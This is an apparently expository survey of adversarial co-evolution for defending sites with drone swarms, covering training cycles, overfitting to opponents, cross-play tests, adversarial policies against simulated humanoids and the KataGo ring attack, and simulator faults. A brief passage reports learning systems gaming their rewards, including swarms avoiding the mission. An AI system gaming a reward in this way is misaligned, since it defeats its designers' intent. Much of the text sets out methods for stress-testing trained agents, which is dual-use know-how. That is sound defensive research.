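The training signal in reinforcement learning can fade gradually. Under the Elo model, the effect of a small improvement on the win rate is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current chance of winning. This effect is about 25 times smaller at 99% than in an even match. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent therefore learns almost nothing from training against a much weaker opponent. A finer score can help, because even if every Blue patrol loses the site, measuring how long each one delayed the attackers may still show which is better.

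### Fewer cycles with a longer memory

Training against several past opponents makes it harder to return to a tactic that one of them can beat. Kumar and colleagues tested this in Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer. Their method, Digital Red Queen, evolves a new champion in each round against earlier ones. They varied the number of earlier champions over 96 runs, each with a different starting program, and counted cycles, or sets of three champions that beat one another in a circle. Raising that number from one to ten cut the total number of cycles by 77%.

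Kumar and colleagues give only this percentage, not the counts behind it. Chance can also create cycles. If a coin toss decides each pairing among three programs, a cycle will appear a quarter of the time. They averaged each battle over 20 simulations, which reduces this effect but cannot rule it out for close matches. A more cautious count would include only wins by a clear margin.

Fewer cycles also do not guarantee a matching gain in strength. The researchers tested their champions against 317 programs written by people and kept out of the evolution. The share that a champion defeated or tied with rose over the rounds at every history length, even when each new program faced only the previous champion. Core War evidently has a transitive part strong enough for programs to improve overall while some of them still beat one another in circles. (How to build and use an archive of past opponents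 is a separate design problem.)

### What proofs and stabilising methods establish

Mathematicians have begun to prove when co-evolution will succeed, but so far only for simple games. *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (Lehre and Lin, 2024) studies a version of the bigger-number game in which one side evolves designs and the other evolves tests. Both are strings of bits, and a design passes a test if it has at least as many ones. The two sides take turns. On its turn, each side makes many mutated copies of its current string and keeps the best.

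With a low enough mutation rate and enough copies, the algorithm gets close to the strongest design and the hardest test in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length. The two sides keep overtaking each other by small amounts, so neither gets far enough ahead to cause disengagement.

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm that treats the design and the test as one candidate needs exponential time. That comparison somewhat favors co-evolution, because the ordinary algorithm rewards only a design that passes its own test. A mediocre design paired with an easy test can meet that goal, after which the search drifts at random. The game also has no cycles, so the proof does not cover how to escape them.

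Benford and Lehre cover games that can contain cycles. Their result applies to any game in which both players have the same moves, take turns, see everything and face no chance events. For a game with $n$ positions, their algorithm finds an optimal strategy with high probability within

$$n^{O(\bar s)}$$

games, where $\bar s$ depends on how the positions connect. For many games $\bar s$ stays constant or grows only like $\log n$. The algorithm maintains a probability for each possible move in each position, which preserves variety better than a single champion does. In earlier work, they proved that any co-evolutionary algorithm that keeps only one individual between generations is inefficient on a certain class of zero-sum games.

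The earlier proof supports keeping more than the latest winner, but neither result limits how long training a swarm could take. Drones move at the same time, see only part of the scene and are subject to chance. The algorithm also lists a move for every possible position, which is impossible for vehicles in continuous space.

Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, try to stop the circling directly by giving each population a long-lasting reference opponent called a marker. A policy's fitness combines its result against the marker with its average result against current opponents, and the marker changes only when a replacement meets set conditions. They show that the method approaches an equilibrium much faster than it drifts away again. Their analysis covers symmetric games in which the players' interests are exactly opposed, and assumes bounded scores and evaluations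 that depend only weakly on one another.

They also tested several methods on rock-paper-scissors and on larger games of the same kind. The table shows how far each method ended from the equilibrium, by a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (lower is better).

| Method | 3 strategies | 100 strategies | 1,000 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution alone | 0.088 | 0.0122 | 0.0114 |
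| Evolution with a marker | 0.00051 | 0.0043 | 0.0108 |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 0.0000054 | 0.0113 | 0.0112 |
| Growing pool of best responses | 0.00071 | 0.0117 | 0.0011 |

The marker helped evolution greatly in the smallest game, but optimistic gradient descent, which uses the previous step to anticipate the next one, ended about a hundred times closer to the equilibrium. The marker method did best with 100 strategies. With 1,000, it covered only about 4% of the distance to the equilibrium, and the growing pool did far better. Shi and colleagues could make these comparisons because they knew each game's equilibrium. Nobody knows the equilibrium of a realistic swarm contest, so a training run that has stopped circling may have settled far from it without anyone noticing.

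## Overfitting to the opponents used in training

Even if a training run stops cycling, the Blue policy it produces can still be overfitted to its opponents, meaning that it does well against the Reds it trained with and much worse against others.

An invented example shows how this happens. Blue can mass its defenders north of a site, which stops 90% of attacks from the north and 10% of attacks from the south. Or it can spread them out, which stops 70% of attacks from either side. If the training Red comes from the north nine times in ten, massing wins

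$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

of the runs and spreading out wins 0.70, so a good search will choose massing. Against a Red that comes from each side equally often, massing wins only half its runs, and against one that always comes from the south it wins 10%. The search did its job correctly, because the training score depended on one Red and massing really was the better response to it.

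Neural networks have a further problem, because training corrects them only in the situations that come up. If no Red turns back halfway during training, the network's reaction to one that does has never been corrected and could be sensible or absurd.

In self-play, both sides can overfit at once. Blue may learn to ignore a feint that this particular Red always makes, while Red learns to rely on Blue ignoring it. The two can look evenly matched in training, yet each can still do badly against an opponent it hasn't trained against.

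### Pairing sides from separate runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, devised a test for this. They repeated the same two-player training several times, changing only the random seed, so each run produced its own pair of policies. They then let every first player meet every second player and put the results in a cross-play table. The diagonal of the table holds the pairs that trained together, and the other cells hold pairs that had never met. If $\bar D$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average everywhere else, the proportional loss is

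$$R = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

They called the effect joint-policy correlation. Each cell was the two players' combined reward, averaged over 100 episodes.

The main game was laser tag on a small grid, where each player sees only part of the scene. A player scores a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light, and the player who is hit loses nothing. There were also two simpler games, one in which the players collected apples and one in which each walked to a destination. The last column of the table shows the loss after training with a version of policy-space response oracles, in which each new policy learnt against a mixture of other policies.

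| Game | Trained together | From separate runs | Loss | Loss after training against mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 13% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 15% |
| Collecting apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Walking to destinations | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2.2% | none |

(The medium-map losses here follow from the printed averages. The paper itself gives 62.5% and 8.2%, which do not match them.)

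The separate training runs differed only in their random seed, yet on the large map, policies from different runs lost almost three quarters of their reward when paired with each other. The loss was greater on larger maps, which Lanctot and colleagues link to the players seeing a smaller share of the map. A player that cannot see its opponent has to guess where the opponent is, and habits learnt from one opponent lead it to guess confidently. There was almost no loss in the apple and walking games, presumably because neither player needed to anticipate the other.

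These figures are from 2017, for two agents on a grid using the learning algorithms of the time, so they don't show how much a modern swarm would lose. The test is still useful, and it needs no new training if the designers have already repeated their training runs.

The formula needs adapting for a contest between Blue and Red, because in a zero-sum game the two rewards always add up to zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Using Blue's score alone avoids this, but that score reflects overfitting on both sides. When unfamiliar opponents meet, Blue's score falls if Blue has overfitted and rises if Red has. If both have overfitted to the same degree, the two effects cancel and $\bar D$ equals $\bar O$. A drop in Blue's score therefore shows that Blue depends more on familiar opponents than Red does, but both sides could be badly overfitted without any drop. The original formula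 works for team-mates, who share a reward. A designer whose drones each have their own network could use it to check whether drones from different training runs can fly together.

### A base defence tested against its own kind of attacker

Many swarm studies test against fixed opponents, and what their results mean depends on how far the test differed from the training.

*The American Way of Swarm* (Schuety and Will, 2018), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, simulated 50 Blue drones protecting a base against 150 attackers. The Blue drones only search for attackers and report their positions, and other forces then remove the detected attackers from the game. Drones share a map of priorities. A sighting marks the surrounding area as urgent, and a completed search lowers the priority of the area searched. Six numbers control how each side uses its map and moves. A genetic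 algorithm improved the two sides in turn over 30 generations and 780,000 games.

Blue's training scores could not measure its progress because Red was improving too. Schuety and Will therefore tested Blue every five generations against a fixed baseline Red, made up of the best attackers from two earlier runs of the same system. They report that training reduced average damage to the base by 78% to 82%, but these are percentage points. Damage fell from just over 120% to 41%, a relative cut of about two thirds. Much of the reduction came before the algorithm had bred any new settings, when choosing the ten best of Blue's 100 starting ones brought damage down to 70%.

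The researchers varied the attackers' starting points between games to stop Blue from memorising them. Chance also affected whether drones detected attackers and whether shots did damage. The map, the size of the forces and the six numbers available to Red stayed the same.

The final training run did not include the baseline Red, but Blue may still have trained against similar opponents. The two earlier runs started from different populations and ended with very similar Reds, so the Reds in the final run probably came to resemble the baseline too. The result supports the claim that evolved settings protect this base much better than random ones against strong attackers of this type, but it provides little evidence about other types.

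The researchers' explanation of the evolved settings shows where Blue could be vulnerable. The drones searched out to about the greatest range at which Red was expected to fire, and not much further, which would be a mistake against attackers with a longer range. The drones also gave little weight to the areas where intelligence predicted an attack, because the rules required only that at least one of Red's five starting points be there. That would be a mistake if the intelligence were better than the game assumed.

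Schuety and Will proposed a check for this overfitting but left it to future work. Designers would change one assumption about Red, such as its range, evolve a new Red under the new assumption, and play it against the original Blue swarm. The increase in damage would show how much Blue had relied on the old assumption.

### Swapping the scripts

Strickland (2022), in *Coordinating Team Tactics for Swarm-vs.-Swarm Adversarial Games*, tested a policy against an opponent it had not trained on. The simulated teams flew fixed-wing aircraft and used two scripted tactics. In the greedy tactic, each aircraft turns toward the nearest opponent. In the paired tactic, two aircraft try to catch one opponent between them. Strickland trained a neural network to choose, ten times a second, whether an aircraft uses the greedy tactic, joins a particular team-mate in the paired tactic, or steers freely.

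Each version of the network trained in fights of two against two or four against four, against a team that used a single script. Strickland then tested each version from new starting positions, with up to 64 aircraft a side, and against both scripts. The score gives equal weight to keeping one's own aircraft and destroying the opponent's, so an even fight scores 0.5.

Changing the script made almost no difference. Averaged over the six team sizes, the networks trained in two-against-two fights scored about 0.67 against the greedy script, whichever script they had trained on. Against the paired script, the network that had trained on it averaged 0.65 and the other averaged 0.64.

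The small drop is weak evidence against overfitting, because a policy that has learnt little from its opponent has few of that opponent's habits to rely on and would be expected to drop only slightly. The trained networks seem to have learnt little. An untrained network, which chooses tactics more or less at random, scored about 0.6 against the greedy script and 0.57 against the paired one, so random choice accounted for roughly half of the trained networks' advantage over an even fight. The reward also showed no clear rise during training.

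The two scripts were also closely related. Both were among the network's own options, and an aircraft using the paired tactic falls back on the greedy one whenever it has no partner. The test supports only the claim that the learned switching works at many team sizes against two similar, unchanging opponents. Strickland notes that the networks cannot distinguish a decoy from a real attacker and would be vulnerable to a team that used decoys. Strickland also left testing against learning opponents for later work.

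### Random variation within one kind of attack

The weaving attackers in the site defence of Douglas and colleagues vary more from run to run than either of Strickland's scripts. Each one has a random starting point, and its path swings from side to side by a random amount and at a random rate. If $\theta$ stands for these random values, the search maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V(b, r_\theta)\big],$$

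which is Blue's average score over all the weaving attackers $r_\theta$ that the simulator can produce. This prevents Blue from memorising a path. It doesn't prevent Blue from relying on what all these attackers have in common, which is that they weave steadily towards the site and ignore the defenders. Running more simulations would estimate the average more precisely and would still include no attacker that behaves differently.

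The researchers also varied the number of attackers from 10 to 30 and gave Blue up to one and a half times as many drones. With the largest advantage, the best teams won 88% of runs against 10 attackers and 52% against 30. But the researchers built a separate team for each combination of numbers, so the results show that the search method works for larger battles, but not how well a team built for 10 attackers would do against 20.

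Their own experiments suggest that teams can come to depend on the size of the battle, since some rules that worked in small fights failed in large ones. The last stage of the method corrected for this by re-scoring small groups of defenders by how well they did in large teams. With 26 defenders against 20 attackers, this raised the average win rate of the top tenth of teams from 23% to 45%. The teams also relied on very few rules. Removing the four least common rules made almost no difference, but removing the most common one as well cut performance sharply. Prediction was one of the two rules that dominated the best teams, so an attacker that made the predictions wrong could do a lot of damage.

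The teams produced by Douglas and colleagues' search depend on the attacker model used in it. Their description of the approach as agnostic to the attacker model applies to the search itself, which needs only win rates and could run again with different attackers.

### Changing the opponents as the strategies improve

Li and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting in their capture-the-flag study and measured the result. Two teams of three vessels play on a field 160 metres long. A team scores by taking the other's flag back to one of its own corners, and a vessel can tag opponents that enter its half. The competition ranks teams by total captures, so a large win is worth more than a narrow one.

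The FAMOU system starts with four handwritten strategies. It picks a promising one and gives a language model its code, the rules of the game and its results against each opponent. The model writes a complete new program. FAMOU checks that the program runs, then plays it against a pool of opponents. This process runs for 400 rounds in total. Two similar systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, kept the same opponents throughout. FAMOU differs from them in three ways.

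- When a new program becomes the best so far, it joins the opponent pool with a high weight. Later programs then have to beat earlier champions as well as the original opponents.
- FAMOU finds the opponent that gives the champion the most trouble and doubles that opponent's weight in the score. With five equally weighted opponents, the hardest one's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and each of the others falls to 0.15.
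- Three games per opponent give only a rough ranking. FAMOU confirms a champion with 20 games against each opponent.

The extra weight could itself cause overfitting. If the same opponent stayed the hardest and its weight doubled again, that opponent would make up 80% of the score, and a program could do well by specialising against it. Another doubling would take the weight above 1, so the rule needs a cap, which the published formula lacks.

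For the comparison, the researchers ran each system three times with each of two language models. They tested the results in 20 games against each of ten opponents. Five opponents had been in the training pool from the start, including the four strategies the search began with. The other five were held out, meaning they played no part in training or selection. The table gives the average win rates, some of which are calculated from the published averages.

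| System and language model | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.743 | 0.617 | 0.126 |
| ShinkaEvolve, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.780 | 0.342 | 0.438 |
| OpenEvolve, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.688 | 0.312 | 0.376 |
| FAMOU, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.776 | 0.530 | 0.246 |
| ShinkaEvolve, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.523 | 0.335 | 0.188 |
| OpenEvolve, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.452 | 0.262 | 0.190 |

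With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against the training opponents but far worse against unseen ones. A designer who looked only at the training opponents would have wrongly picked ShinkaEvolve. The difference on unseen opponents, 0.275, is large compared with the variation between repeated runs (standard deviations of 0.054 and 0.072).

With Gemini, FAMOU again had the highest win rate against unseen opponents, but its drop was larger than those of the other two systems. Those systems had never become strong against the familiar opponents, so their win rates had less room to fall. The size of the drop can therefore mislead on its own, and the win rate against unseen opponents is a better guide for choosing a strategy. That rate also depends on which unseen opponents are chosen, since five easier ones would have raised every score in the column.

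### Which changes helped

Using Gemini, Li and colleagues removed the three changes one at a time to try to separate their effects. They measured a combined score that weighted the win rate at 70% and the winning margin at 30%.

| Version | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Full FAMOU | 0.521 |
| Without adding champions | 0.450 |
| Without extra weight on the hardest opponent | 0.424 |
| Without long evaluation | 0.385 |
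| Without all three | 0.432 |

Removing the long evaluation hurt most, which fits the rank correlation of only 0.11 between three-game scores and longer evaluations. Such a weak correlation is unsurprising, because if two programs are evenly matched, a win rate from three games has a standard error of about 29 percentage points, compared with 11 for 20 games. FAMOU also uses these scores to decide which programs join the pool and which opponent gets more weight, so a lucky program could become a champion and an unlucky result could give the wrong opponent more weight. That would explain why the version without long evaluation scored lower than the version without any of the three changes.

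The evidence for this ranking is thin, however, because the researchers ran each reduced version only once. The same score had a standard deviation of 0.108 across three runs of the full system with Gemini. Removing the long evaluation lowered the score by 0.136, only slightly more than that, and the other changes had smaller effects. The paper reports a significant benefit from the long evaluation (p = 0.002), but its tests compare win rates across the ten opponents within single runs, so the order could still differ in another run. The combined score also mixes seen and unseen opponents, so readers cannot tell from it which changes made the strategies less dependent on their training opponents.

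Extra computation may also explain part of FAMOU's lead. All three systems ran for 400 rounds, but FAMOU played more games in those rounds because of its long evaluations and growing pool. Giving the other systems the same number of games would show how much of the lead came from the choice of opponents.

The researchers also tested the strategies against opponents outside the handwritten pool, by playing the best ones from the six combinations of system and language model against one another. FAMOU with DeepSeek had the highest average win rate, 0.698. With DeepSeek, OpenEvolve's strategies beat ShinkaEvolve's despite having scored lower against the ten standard opponents, so a benchmark score can be a poor predictor of a particular contest. FAMOU's strategy also came third in the simulation part of the 2026 competition and first on real vessels, so it could compete with strategies that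 other teams had written.

These results all come from one game with three vessels a side, and a larger swarm can divide up its work in many more ways. The five unseen opponents were also fixed, and Li and colleagues did not train a new one specifically to beat FAMOU's strategy. The strategy's win rate against such an opponent may be far below the reported 0.617.

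## Narrow exploits and faults of the simulator

Opponents trained specifically to beat one strong policy have often won with behaviour that would lose to almost any other policy. Such a win may be a narrow exploit, meaning an attack that works only against one policy, under particular conditions, or because of a fault in the simulator.

A search might find that Blue's drones collide whenever a Red drone hovers at the edge of the site. The cause may be a quirk of one trained network, which retraining from another random seed might remove. It may be a design flaw that every version of the swarm shares, such as a rule for making room that pushes drones into their neighbours. Or the simulator may be wrong, perhaps because its drones respond more slowly than real ones or because it scores a near miss as a crash. The run that exposed the problem looks the same in all three cases, but the first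 calls for retraining the network, the second for redesigning the swarm and the third for correcting the simulator.

### Why a search keeps finding the same failure

A search that scores Red only by its wins gives no extra credit for finding a second way to win. Suppose a swarm has two flaws. One random Red policy in 100 triggers the first flaw and wins 90% of its runs, and one in 10,000 triggers the second and wins 95%. A starting population of 200 will contain about two policies that trigger the first flaw and, 98% of the time, none that trigger the second. Selection copies the early winners and mutation varies them, so policies that use the first flaw soon fill the population. Partial versions of the second attack lose and disappear. The search ends with 200 successful attacks that all depend on one flaw, although the other attack would have scored higher.

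This can produce a result like that of Jung and colleagues, who traced 1,228 failed runs to a single root cause. One remedy is to block the known failure and search again. Another is a quality-diversity search, which keeps the best attack in each of many categories, so a new kind of attack does not have to outscore the old kind to be kept. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a quality-diversity tool that looks for varied situations in which a trained team plays badly. The designer still has to choose the categories, and if two flaws fall into the same one, the search keeps only the higher-scoring attack.

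### Simulated humanoids that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers against humanoid robots in a physics simulator. The target policies had learnt by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze each target and trained an attacker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the attacker only for winning.

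In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of matches, and the trained attacker stopped it in 86%. The attacker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Two controls helped to explain this. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so an unfamiliar sight was not enough to make the runner fall. The researchers then hid the attacker from the runner by fixing the opponent's reported position at a typical starting value. The runner now won 99% of games against the attacker, which showed that the attacker had been winning through what the runner saw rather than by getting in its way. Hiding the ordinary blocker in the same way made the runner lose more often (78% of games instead of 47%).

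The results varied with the game and the target. In a penalty shoot-out, random and motionless opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so a win there is weaker evidence of a clever attack. In sumo wrestling, an attacker that falls over loses, so the attacker learnt to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one wrestler fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two other wrestlers, trained from different random seeds, the method won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents managed. The first wrestler's weakness therefore came largely from its own training run.

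Gleave and colleagues also tried to fix the weakness by training the runner further against the attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained further against only the attacker lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Mixing in games against the ordinary blocker preserved more of that ability, but that blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%.

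They then trained new attackers against the repaired runners, and these attackers won at least as often as the first one had, by lying where the runner would trip over them. The new attackers also beat the original runner, so it had been vulnerable to tripping from the start. The first search missed this because confusing the runner was already enough to win.

Attackers trained with a reward for winning may also fail to find some of the target's failures. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write more detailed rewards for each target and revise them based on training results. In the runner game, attackers won 51% of games with the plain reward and 80% with the tailored one. Extra training on the moments when a mistake would harm the runner most raised this to 85%. In three simulated driving tasks, the full method raised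 the success rate from about 30% to between 54% and 60%.

However, Gleave and colleagues had achieved 86% with the plain reward in the same game, so the size of the gain depends on how well the later study reproduced the older method. More wins also don't necessarily mean more flaws, because the tailored reward for sumo includes points for standing upright and controlling the ring, which could simply produce a better wrestler.

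### A champion Go program that loses to a beginner's moves

The humanoids were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo uses a neural network to judge positions and then searches ahead. It plays better with more search steps per move.

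The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learnt only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to see how it would play any position, but it could not read the network's weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo, because an untrained attacker learns little if it always loses.

The first attack exploited the scoring rules. Under the rules KataGo trained with, a few hopeless enemy stones stop an area from counting as territory, whereas human players would normally agree to remove them before counting. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's area and lured KataGo into passing. The attacker then passed too, ending the game while it was ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search.

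It is debatable whether this is a flaw in KataGo or in the scoring. KataGo lost under the rules it was set to play by, but few Go players would call it the weaker side. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

They searched for attacks again, this time against the patched program, and found a much more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 search steps per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million steps, which can take more than an hour per move,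 it still won 36 of 50 games.

The attack on the scoring took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's own training, and the ring attack took about 14%, partly because the researchers trained the ring attacker against versions of KataGo that searched ahead. Even so, they had to block the scoring exploit before training found the important one, the ring attack.

The ring attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. This cycle includes a program far above human level, although Czarnecki and colleagues had proposed that such cycles become less common among the strongest players.

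The ring attacker exposed a weakness that KataGo shares with other Go programs, although it rarely beat those programs itself. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both very strong programs, because it chooses its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and those predictions were often wrong for other programs. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games, learnt the idea and used it without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program run by someone else and also beat Leela Zero. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo and two further programs in the same way.

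### Repairs that stop one attack at a time

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired program, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 search steps.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. The first was KataGo's own, after more than twice as much of this practice. For the second, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program.

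| Repaired program | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | Ring | 512 | 81% |
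| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Five of the six attacks are variations on the ring that change its size or the stones inside it. The sixth is the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then prevent it from recapturing. People find the ring attacks about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one did not reliably carry over to another.

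The nine-round experiment also shows the limits of testing against past opponents. The final program beat all eight earlier attackers, so a grid of results like Cliff and Miller's would have shown steady historical progress. But an attacker that had never played any of the intermediate programs then beat it in 81% of games, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program.

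The repairs did make attacks harder. That same attacker won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 search steps. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the win rate of the first attack in the table fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 steps. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, if someone finds a way to generate them with less computation.

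Changing the network's structure has had mixed results. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two network types and reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games recorded by Wang and colleagues and did not train a new attacker, so the figure can be compared with the early success of KataGo's own repair. Outside Go, Peng and colleagues tested published defences, including retraining, against their disruptive bystanders and concluded that existing techniques offer little protection.

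Go programs still appear to have this weakness. In August 2026 the former world number one Ke Jie said in a live broadcast that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving the program a head start of nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is a player's account, not a controlled test, but the expert on Wang and colleagues' team had also won after giving nine stones.

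KataGo is much harder to beat in ordinary play. In July 2026 South Korea's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it in the second game of a match after losing the first. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, Shin started with a two-stone advantage, needed almost five hours and won by four and a half points. A player of Shin's strength needs a head start to beat KataGo by playing well, but someone who knows the exploit can win even after giving KataGo a head start.

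Blue can therefore do better on average against ordinary opponents, or be patched against one known attack, without doing any better against the worst possible Red. The Go results suggest treating any exploit that is found as one example of a wider class. After each patch, designers should train a new attacker against the patched swarm rather than count the old attacker's defeat as evidence of general robustness.

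### Findings that the model creates

Some exploits disappear when the simulator changes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which learning systems earned rewards in ways their designers didn't intend, as Jiang's swarms did when their original rewards taught them to avoid the mission. Searches can also exploit the simulated physics, as in ghost herding, in which destroyed defenders kept repelling attackers. A search has no information about which parts of a model are realistic, so it will exploit a modeling mistake as readily as a real weakness.

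A modelling choice can also produce a false result without any exploit. Before the anchorage study by Decraene and colleagues, another study had raised the number of waypoints on Red's routes by hand and found that three gave the most effective attacks. Decraene and colleagues investigated and found that the runs had probably been too short for Red's vessels to reach a fourth waypoint.

Under such a limit, a fourth or fifth waypoint cannot improve the result. It only adds numbers for the search to tune, which makes good routes harder to find, so the best scores will tend to come from the longest route that fits into the run. The apparent optimum was probably set by the time limit. The simplest check is to double the limit and see whether the optimum moves. Designers should do this whenever the best solution lies at the edge of what the simulator allows.

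Even a sound assumption can decide which tactic wins. In *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior*, Olson, Hintze and colleagues (2012) co-evolved simulated prey with a predator. Each run put one predator among 50 identical prey for 2,000 time steps. The prey scored higher the longer they survived, and nothing rewarded them for staying together.

The researchers repeated the whole experiment with and without one rule. When the rule was on, the predator's chance of catching its target was

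$$P_{\text{capture}} = \frac{1}{A},$$

where $A$ is the number of prey, including the target, that the predator can see close to the target. It always catches a lone animal, but an attack on a visible cluster of ten succeeds only one time in ten. The predator can attack at most once every ten steps, so each failed attack also costs it time.

After 1,200 generations, the prey had evolved cohesive swarming in 70% of the 180 repetitions with the confusion rule and in none of those without it, where they scattered as widely as they could. With the rule, the predators learnt to pick off prey at the edge of the swarm, where fewer other animals were in view.

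Olson and colleagues varied the rule to isolate its effect, and it has some basis in nature. A review they cite found signs of confusion in 16 of 25 predator-prey systems. Simulated drones will learn to fly close together if a tight group confuses the attacker's tracking, and to spread out if the tracking is perfect. Running more generations cannot show which tactic is right. Drone designers have to measure how well a real sensor follows one drone among many, then repeat the search over the plausible range.

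### Checking a found exploit

The first check is to replay the attack on new random seeds, which filters out attacks that succeeded by luck. Each replay should have a matching run in which Red stays still or acts randomly, as in the humanoid study, because Blue may fail in that situation whatever Red does.

Next, designers can vary conditions such as the starting positions, wind, sensor noise and number of vehicles, one at a time. The separately trained Go attacker looks highly effective at 512 search steps and almost harmless at 4,096, so a win rate from either setting alone would have been misleading. Designers also need to vary settings that exist only in the simulator, such as the time step. If halving the time step removes the exploit, the cause is almost certainly numerical.

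Trying the attack on other policies helps show whether it exploits a quirk of one network or a flaw that others share. The tester can start with copies of Blue trained from other seeds, then move on to swarms of a different design. Replaying the attack exactly is not enough, as the low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo showed. The tester should also let the attacker train for a while against each new policy, or have a person try the same idea.

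The next step is to test the exploit in a more detailed simulator, ideally one built independently, since one that shares the first simulator's code may share its faults. The added detail should cover whatever the exploit depends on. In *AgilePE*, an evading drone learnt to dash past a scripted pursuer and then circle behind it, staying out of view because the pursuer could not turn fast enough. This tactic depends on small delays, so the simulator included a lag of about 45 milliseconds in thrust and 30 milliseconds in turning, and randomly varied both lags and the strength of the drone's responses during training. The tactic could have been an artefact if the simulated pursuer had been more sluggish than a real one.

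The researchers then ran the learnt policies on real quadcopters without retraining. The evader again dashed to one side and slipped behind the pursuer, and it also broke the pursuer's view by swinging rapidly from left to right. This is good evidence that the tactics are physically possible, but little evidence of how often they work, because the study shows individual manoeuvres and gives no success rate for the flights. Each side had one drone, and an external motion-capture system gave them better position information than most drones would have outdoors.

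Other trials have reproduced group failures on hardware. Jung and colleagues' formation of real drones crashed, Raven's false data disturbed small drones, and Adversarial Minority Influence drew a robot away from its team-mates. Together, the trials show that some weaknesses found in simulation are real, but the trials are too few and too small to estimate what share of simulated exploits would also work on hardware.

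An attack that fails on hardware may still expose a real weakness. The real drones may respond slightly differently from the simulated ones, and a small adjustment could make the attack work. Before dismissing it, the designers should correct the simulator to match the flights and retrain Red.

### When a narrow exploit matters

An exploit that needs bizarre behaviour or a rare starting position still matters, because an opponent who knows about it can create those conditions. Suppose an attack always succeeds from 5% of starting positions, and Blue wins 95% of runs from the others. Blue then wins about 90% of runs if starting positions are random, but none if Red can choose where to start.

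An exploit matters only if a real opponent could find it and repeat it. Finding one usually takes a great deal of practice. The humanoid attackers trained for 20 million time steps against a copy of their target, and an opponent without a copy of the swarm's software could not do the same. But copies can leak, and an opponent can learn to exploit a flaw on one system and then use it against another that shares the flaw. The people who beat other Go programs with the ring attack needed no access to those programs' networks. No real opponent can reproduce an exploit that depends on a simulator fault, so the right response is to correct the simulator and search again.

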